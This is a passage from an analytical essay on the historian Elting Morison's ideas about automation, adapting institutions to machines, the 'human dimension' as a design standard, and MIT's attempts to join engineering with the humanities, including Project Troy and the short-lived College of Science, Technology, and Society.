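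This is strong evidence against the prediction of mass unemployment in the 1960s, but weaker evidence about automation and jobs in general, because wartime spending was also raising the demand for workers. Obvious signs of the machines' effect on the labor market appeared after the recession of 1973–74. According to the economist David Autor, wages rose mainly for workers at the top and bottom of the range of skill and income, while those in the middle, whose jobs were easier to automate, lost ground. By then few people were discussing automation, and politicians blamed Japan for lost factory jobs.

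The survey of industries is also relevant to Morison's claim about pace. If nearly half of the country's largest industries expected no automation for a decade, the machines were not outrunning everyone in 1966. Morison could reply that banks and telephone companies, which everyone used, were changing quickly even if many factories were not. But his phrase referred to the whole system, for which the evidence is mixed.

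It is harder to settle whether institutions adjust by themselves. The commission's optimism was conditional. Daniel Bell, a sociologist who served on it, said full employment was no problem where a government "is willing to use the fiscal powers available to it." That is deliberate management, which is closer to Morison's view than to a belief that the economy would adjust without help. The inattention of the 1970s also counts against automatic adjustment, since a country is unlikely to adapt well to a change after it stops paying attention to it.

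None of this evidence is about understanding or purpose. Unemployment can be 3.4 percent in an economy that nobody understands or would have chosen, and some Americans said so at the time. Students at Berkeley made the computer punch card a symbol of regimentation, and some burned theirs. In 1972 *The Limits to Growth*, a report for the Club of Rome based on a computer simulation, warned that growing population and industry were driving the world toward collapse. Although the report dealt with pollution and resources, its central concern was that people could not control what their own industry had started, which is closer to the passage on page 209 than most of the argument about jobs had been.

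### Too slow and too fast

Morison's two worries seem to conflict. If institutions hold on to old guns and engines for too long, faster change ought to be welcome, yet on page 209 he treats the rate of change as part of the trouble. Both worries may be about failures to fit machines and institutions together, and his later remarks support this reading. He told *Invention & Technology* that people had all kinds of technical competence and special machinery "that we haven't been able to fit together very successfully", and that human beings should be the reference point for organizing it.

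Morison's cases suggest that speed alone does not cause the harm. In steelmaking, the pace of change was the same for Cambria's farm boys as for the experienced English workmen who resented it, so their different reactions must have come from what each group brought to it. Speed can still do damage by leaving too little time to think. At the 1995 symposium for Morison, MIT News reported, the historian John Staudenmaier said that the history of technology could show how much time people had given to the subtler options, and asked, "How quickly do you have to decide?"

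"Fit" is a weak explanation because it can account for any outcome. Bad fit can explain why an institution resists a machine, or why it adopts one and regrets it. Gunnery at least had an independent test, because anyone could count the hits. A society has no comparable measure unless it first agrees on what it wants from its machines.

In a 1967 review, Hughes accepted Morison's picture of a resistant Navy for the two cases in the book, but pointed out that the Navy was highly receptive to new technology on the eve of the First World War, when it was caught up in the armament race. By the standard of the gunnery case this was a success, since the Navy had learned to take up new machines. But each navy that adapted well gave its rivals a reason to build more, which made the race harder for anyone to stop. An institution can adapt well to its machines and still help create a larger system that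 nobody controls. Roosevelt could end the gunnery dispute because he had authority over the Navy, but no one had authority over all the navies in the arms race.

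## Morison's proposals for organizing adaptation

Nobody had authority over the whole artificial environment, so any plan for managing it had to specify who would act. Morison was often vague about this. He said more about the standard people should apply, and he was most practical about universities, where he had some influence.

### What the books proposed

Early descriptions of *Men, Machines, and Modern Times* state the aim of its proposals but little else. *Engineering and Science* described the problem as how to move easily and rapidly from old to new "in a world where radical change is the steady state." According to an unsigned description printed by a bookseller, the book's aim is "a positive alternative to an Orwellian 1984", and its question is how to manage a system of ideas, energies and machinery so that it conforms to the human dimension. Neither account specifies who would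 do this or how. The gunnery essay's remedy, a shared "grand object", suits a navy or a steel company because someone at the top can announce it.

Morison was more specific eight years later in *From Know-How to Nowhere* (1974), which runs from early canals and an iron-rail mill to the tungsten filament and closes with a chapter called "Some Notes on Visions". According to Kirkus Reviews, he argued that early American engineers had worked toward limited purposes and met distinct human needs, while later technology had no such focus. He saw a "mismatch" between people's power and their confusion about what they needed. He thought the "war on pollution" meant little until people had first considered what place work has in human nature, how much abstraction they can tolerate, and how much power they can hold before they abuse it.

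The 1974 book's practical proposal was ad hoc "committees of public safety" to coordinate research and engineering. This is the most definite procedure in any account of Morison's ideas. It addresses a real gap, since a committee that looks at several projects together might notice effects that no single company or laboratory would see. But Kirkus Reviews doesn't report who would appoint the members or whether they could stop a project, and the word "coordinate" suggests that they could not. The committees would also need a purpose for their coordination, which depended on answers to the questions about human needs, and a panel of engineers has no special qualification to answer those.

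The federal government was already trying something more modest. In 1969 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences and its research council proposed technology assessment, the weighing of a technology's good and bad effects before anyone uses it. Congress soon set up an Office of Technology Assessment. In *Visions*, Elting's brother Robert S. Morison, a physician, traced the method to military target selection, in which analysts compared cost with effectiveness. He thought the calculation always ended at a point where someone had to decide what counted as a benefit and who should get it. He wrote that modern technologists were "so very good at getting you to Paris in three hours" but so poor at telling you what to do there. The 1974 book had convinced him that assessment needed a larger framework.

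### The human dimension

Elting Morison thought people should decide what sort of life they wanted and then build the machinery to support it. He told Invention & Technology that he preferred this to asking what kind of machine could go to the moon and then working out why anyone should colonize it.

Morison explained the standard more fully in "The Uncertain Relation", an essay in *Modern Technology* by Baker, Brooks and colleagues (1980), an issue of the journal *Daedalus*. The essay starts with Alexander Holley, the engineer who did most to establish the Bessemer process in the United States. In 1876 Holley compared a locomotive driver to a rower who feels the oars as part of his own body. The engine gives the driver every attribute of a greater power "except volition", which he must supply himself. Morison drew from this the design rule that machinery must leave room for a whole person,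 including the brain, the nerves and "the gizzard", to fit and act comfortably within it.

The rule can settle some questions about a locomotive's design. A cab in which the driver couldn't see the track or reach the brake would fail, and a designer could find that out by putting a driver in it. But the rule covers only the person at the controls. A railroad also affects passengers, people who live beside the line and farmers who pay its freight rates, and a cab that suits the driver perfectly may do nothing for them. Morison worried more about people like these, whose lives are affected by a technical system they don't operate.

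A harder case is the dialysis machine, which Morison offered as a problem for students. There weren't enough machines for everyone with kidney failure. He asked who should pay, whether engineers could make a cheaper machine that did the same job, who should be treated first and for how long, and whether the treatment prolonged life unduly. His standard favors work on a cheaper and more available machine, and it gives weight to a patient who finds life on dialysis unbearable. But it doesn't settle which of two patients should get the only machine, since the machine would serve both equally well, or how much taxpayers should give up to buy another.

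Robert Morison put the same difficulty more sharply when he asked whether spending $50,000 to keep a leukemia patient "uncomfortably alive" for a year added as much to human happiness as spending it to let twenty taxpayers take their wives to Bermuda. He was criticizing cost-benefit analysis, but Elting's standard of the human dimension has the same gap, because it treats humanity as having one set of needs when most real disputes are about whose needs come first. Elting took no position on dialysis. He wanted students of engineering, economics, government and philosophy to work out an answer together, which suggests that he saw the standard mainly as a starting point for debate.

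### Where the standard would come from

In the *Daedalus* essay, Morison turned to art to find out what human beings need, because he judged the social sciences and humanities scholarship too "cautious, analytic, and cool" for the job. A novel or a painting deals with one particular case, so it preserves what an average leaves out. It also takes its material from the senses, which keeps it to a life-sized scale. Composing it requires deciding what matters in it, so a work of art puts forward values in a way that a measurement of efficiency does not.

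Morison's argument about scale led him to something like a test. Machinery is exaggerated, he wrote, when people "cannot handle or stand" it. This is more useful than a general call for machinery to fit people, because it sets an upper limit without requiring anyone to describe an ideal society.

The trouble is that the limit changes over time. Morison himself cited George Beard, a physician who around 1880 blamed Americans' nervousness on the steam engine, the division of labor, the pocket watch and the telegraph. Beard thought civilization was in a precarious state, yet people came to wear watches without worrying about them. Perhaps adapting harmed them in ways nobody measured, which would fit Morison's fear of a population too dull to change its machines. Or Beard may simply have been wrong. The test can't distinguish between these possibilities, and art won't necessarily settle the question,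 since two good novelists can disagree about the same factory. Morison conceded that his claims for art would probably seem "considerably inflated" and that art had become specialized and lost touch with much of its public.

Morison wrote that the ordinary controls of markets, legislation, mathematical models and executive skill could do little more than direct technology along "the path of its own accelerating development." Edward David, a former presidential science adviser who ran Exxon's research and engineering company, argued almost the reverse in the same issue. He thought special mechanisms for guiding technology would separate it from society, and that people should avoid this by relying on "the usual mechanisms of society", with all their competing views.

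David better answers the question of whose needs count. A market or a legislature lets different people press their own claims, even if unequally, without anyone having to define human needs in advance. He has less to offer on the total effect of all the machines, because people don't buy or vote on that effect.

Morison also assumed that a society could decide what it wanted before the machines arrived. The economist Albert Hirschman called this a mistake at the conference that planned the issue, in a discussion that Baker and colleagues include. He argued that some inventions answer such basic cravings that people adopt them at once, and said, "We are taken over, and then we have regret." He cited stories of slum dwellers in Latin America who preferred television to a balanced diet for their children.

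The historian David Landes replied that culture still affects what people do with a device. From the sixteenth century, buyers outside Europe paid large sums for mechanical clocks but treated them as sophisticated toys. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, thought people had real freedom to choose when a system first appeared but lost it once the system was "set in steel or concrete". If Winner was right, Morison's order of decisions is possible only when a system is new, which is also when people know least about how it will affect them.

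### Trying things out

Morison proposed responding to that ignorance with experiments. He told Invention & Technology that he didn't think people could comprehend the kind of world they wanted for the whole human race, but that they might discover "through experiments of some kind" what support a person needs to live a satisfied life.

He described one such experiment that never happened. Walt Disney had meant EPCOT, in Florida, to be a model community that would try out new technology as it developed and keep changing to learn how to make a good city. Disney's successors used the formulas that had worked at Disney World and opened what Morison called "a first-rate amusement park." He thought this sensible for their purposes, because a working town would have earned less. The example supports his complaint about markets but leaves open who would pay for such an experiment.

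Volvo is a better example, because the company had the money and the authority to act. Morison had spent time at its Swedish plants, where it was modifying the classic Detroit assembly line by building smaller factories. He reported, without giving figures, that smaller groups of people worked more effectively with the machines. Michael Maccoby, who had studied how companies develop new technology, was less encouraging about Sweden at the *Daedalus* conference. He thought Swedes had placed more hope in work as a form of human development than "the workplace can bear", and that workers were finding fulfillment in leisure instead. Maccoby was not discussing Volvo in particular, so both impressions could be accurate.

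Morison also doubted that the lesson would spread. He said that acting on it would take "a radical reorganization of the economy", and he didn't believe that people could make everything small by an act of will while the general drift was toward centralization. They would first need a clear and widely shared view of what they were trying to accomplish. The 1974 committees had a similar problem, since they needed a purpose that they could not supply for themselves.

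### The university as a model

Morison's educational proposals involved specific actors and procedures. According to Moses's essay in Marx and colleagues, the Lewis Commission's 1949 report recommended a School of Humanities and Social Science. It also recommended keeping the rule that every undergraduate take a humanities or social science subject each term, and continuing government-funded research, about which the commission had some misgivings. In a 1957 letter to the Ford Foundation, MIT's president, James Killian, argued for such a university. He wanted the humanities and social sciences to be "essential partners" of science and engineering, so that MIT would both advance engineering and use it to create a better society.

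The course requirement addressed the narrowness of technical training only by adding subjects. A student could take eight of them in four years without connecting any to a bridge or a computer.

Project Troy, the 1950 study of how to reach the Russian population by radio, went further by giving its specialists a single problem. MIT put its dean of humanities, John Burchard, in charge. In a memorandum for Killian, Morison presented Troy as a model of how universities might develop in a culture shaped by technological change. MIT's Center for International Studies and a monthly supper club both grew out of Troy. Jerome Bruner, a Harvard psychologist in the group, remembered that Morison would always raise MIT's "central, moral dilemma", the relation between power and knowledge.

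Troy is good evidence that specialists can teach one another when they have to solve a problem together. It is weaker evidence on the question Morison cared about most, because the State Department had already decided to influence the Russians and the group only had to find effective means of doing so.

### The college that did not last

In the 1970s Morison got a chance to build something permanent. Jerome Wiesner and his provost, Walter Rosenblith, wanted a "curriculum for the twenty-first century" that would give scientists and engineers a historically informed understanding of their society. MIT had wanted this for so long that Morison half-jokingly called the project "the New Jerusalem."

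The Program in Science, Technology, and Society (STS) was originally planned as something larger. According to MIT News' *Professor Emeritus Leo Marx, influential scholar of American history, dies at 102*, Wiesner, Rosenblith and Morison invited Marx in 1975 to help create a College of Science, Technology, and Society. The college was to connect all of MIT's schools and have an undergraduate program, a research center and fellowships. Funding fell short, and the experiment ended in 1982 after five years. The STS program survived inside the School of Humanities and Social Science, where its faculty won provisional approval for a doctoral program in 1987.

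Moses agreed that the college had not attracted enough funding, but he thought it would probably have failed anyway. He said in 1995 that its exclusivity conflicted with MIT's culture, and that Wiesner's less successful ideas almost always challenged the power of the departments. The college was meant to connect every school, so by "exclusivity" Moses probably meant its admissions. He recommended a dual degree partly because students would not need special admission to it. Under his plan, a student would take about nine subjects in engineering and nine in a single field of the humanities, arts or social sciences, and no department would lose any power.

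If Moses was right, the college met the same kind of resistance Morison had found in the Navy. But a shortage of money is enough to explain the failure, and Moses was giving his opinion of something that never got a full trial.

Morison admitted that the effort had not succeeded. In 1982 he wrote that MIT was "not yet a modern university (nor is any other place)." It had added new fields and strengthened old ones, he said, but "we have not succeeded in demonstrating how these fields necessarily interact." According to Hughes, he was especially worried that the humanities had so little to do with the rest of the institute. The admission is serious because he had worked on the problem for more than thirty years, and MIT had a friendly president, able students and plenty of engineers.

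### Slow schooling and fast machines

Even a successful program would have faced two objections. The first is that education takes effect slowly. An undergraduate of 1976 might not run anything important until the end of the century, when the machines would be different. Morison replied that students would face such problems for the rest of their lives, so "it can't ever be too early" to begin. That is a good reason to teach them, but it doesn't shorten the delay. The second objection is that a university doesn't decide what industry builds.

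David Mindell, an STS graduate student who had helped design robotic submarines, replied to the second point at the 1995 symposium. According to MIT News, he said that many engineers feel at the mercy of large processes, and that seeing technology as a social product can show them how a young engineer might make a difference. On this view, a university affects industry through the people it sends there.

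Moses's history of engineering education suggests that the influence often ran the other way. After the Second World War, MIT cut back design and hands-on work to make room for mathematics and science, and its engineering faculty lost interest in manufacturing, management and environmental questions. The weaknesses of this approach probably showed up first in American industry, which had a serious competitiveness problem by 1980. The engineering schools responded by broadening their teaching, which gave humanists some of the breadth they had been requesting for decades.

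Robert Morison met a different obstacle when he taught a section of a course that used his brother's 1974 book. He had expected to discuss competing visions of the future, but he spent most of his effort explaining that a vision different from the present one was possible. When the class came to Henry Adams's thoughts on the dynamo and the Virgin, "scarcely one drooping eyelid" rose. This was only one class, but its students were the kind of readers Elting Morison most needed to reach.

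By the time of his interview with Invention & Technology, Morison had changed his approach. He worked for many years with the Sloan Foundation on bringing technology into liberal arts colleges, and he wanted classes to cover pieces of society's "unfinished business", including dialysis. He had also come to doubt that broadening engineers separately would work. He said that engineers drew their strength from the urge to make something, and that too much attention to social consequences during their training would complicate their lives considerably. He also found liberal arts students extraordinarily hard to interest in technical processes.

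Morison advised a young technologist to find a fellow student in history or philosophy, agree on some difficulty in the world around them, and try to solve it together. This was a two-person version of Project Troy, except that the pair would pick the problem themselves, so the people working on the means would also have chosen the end.
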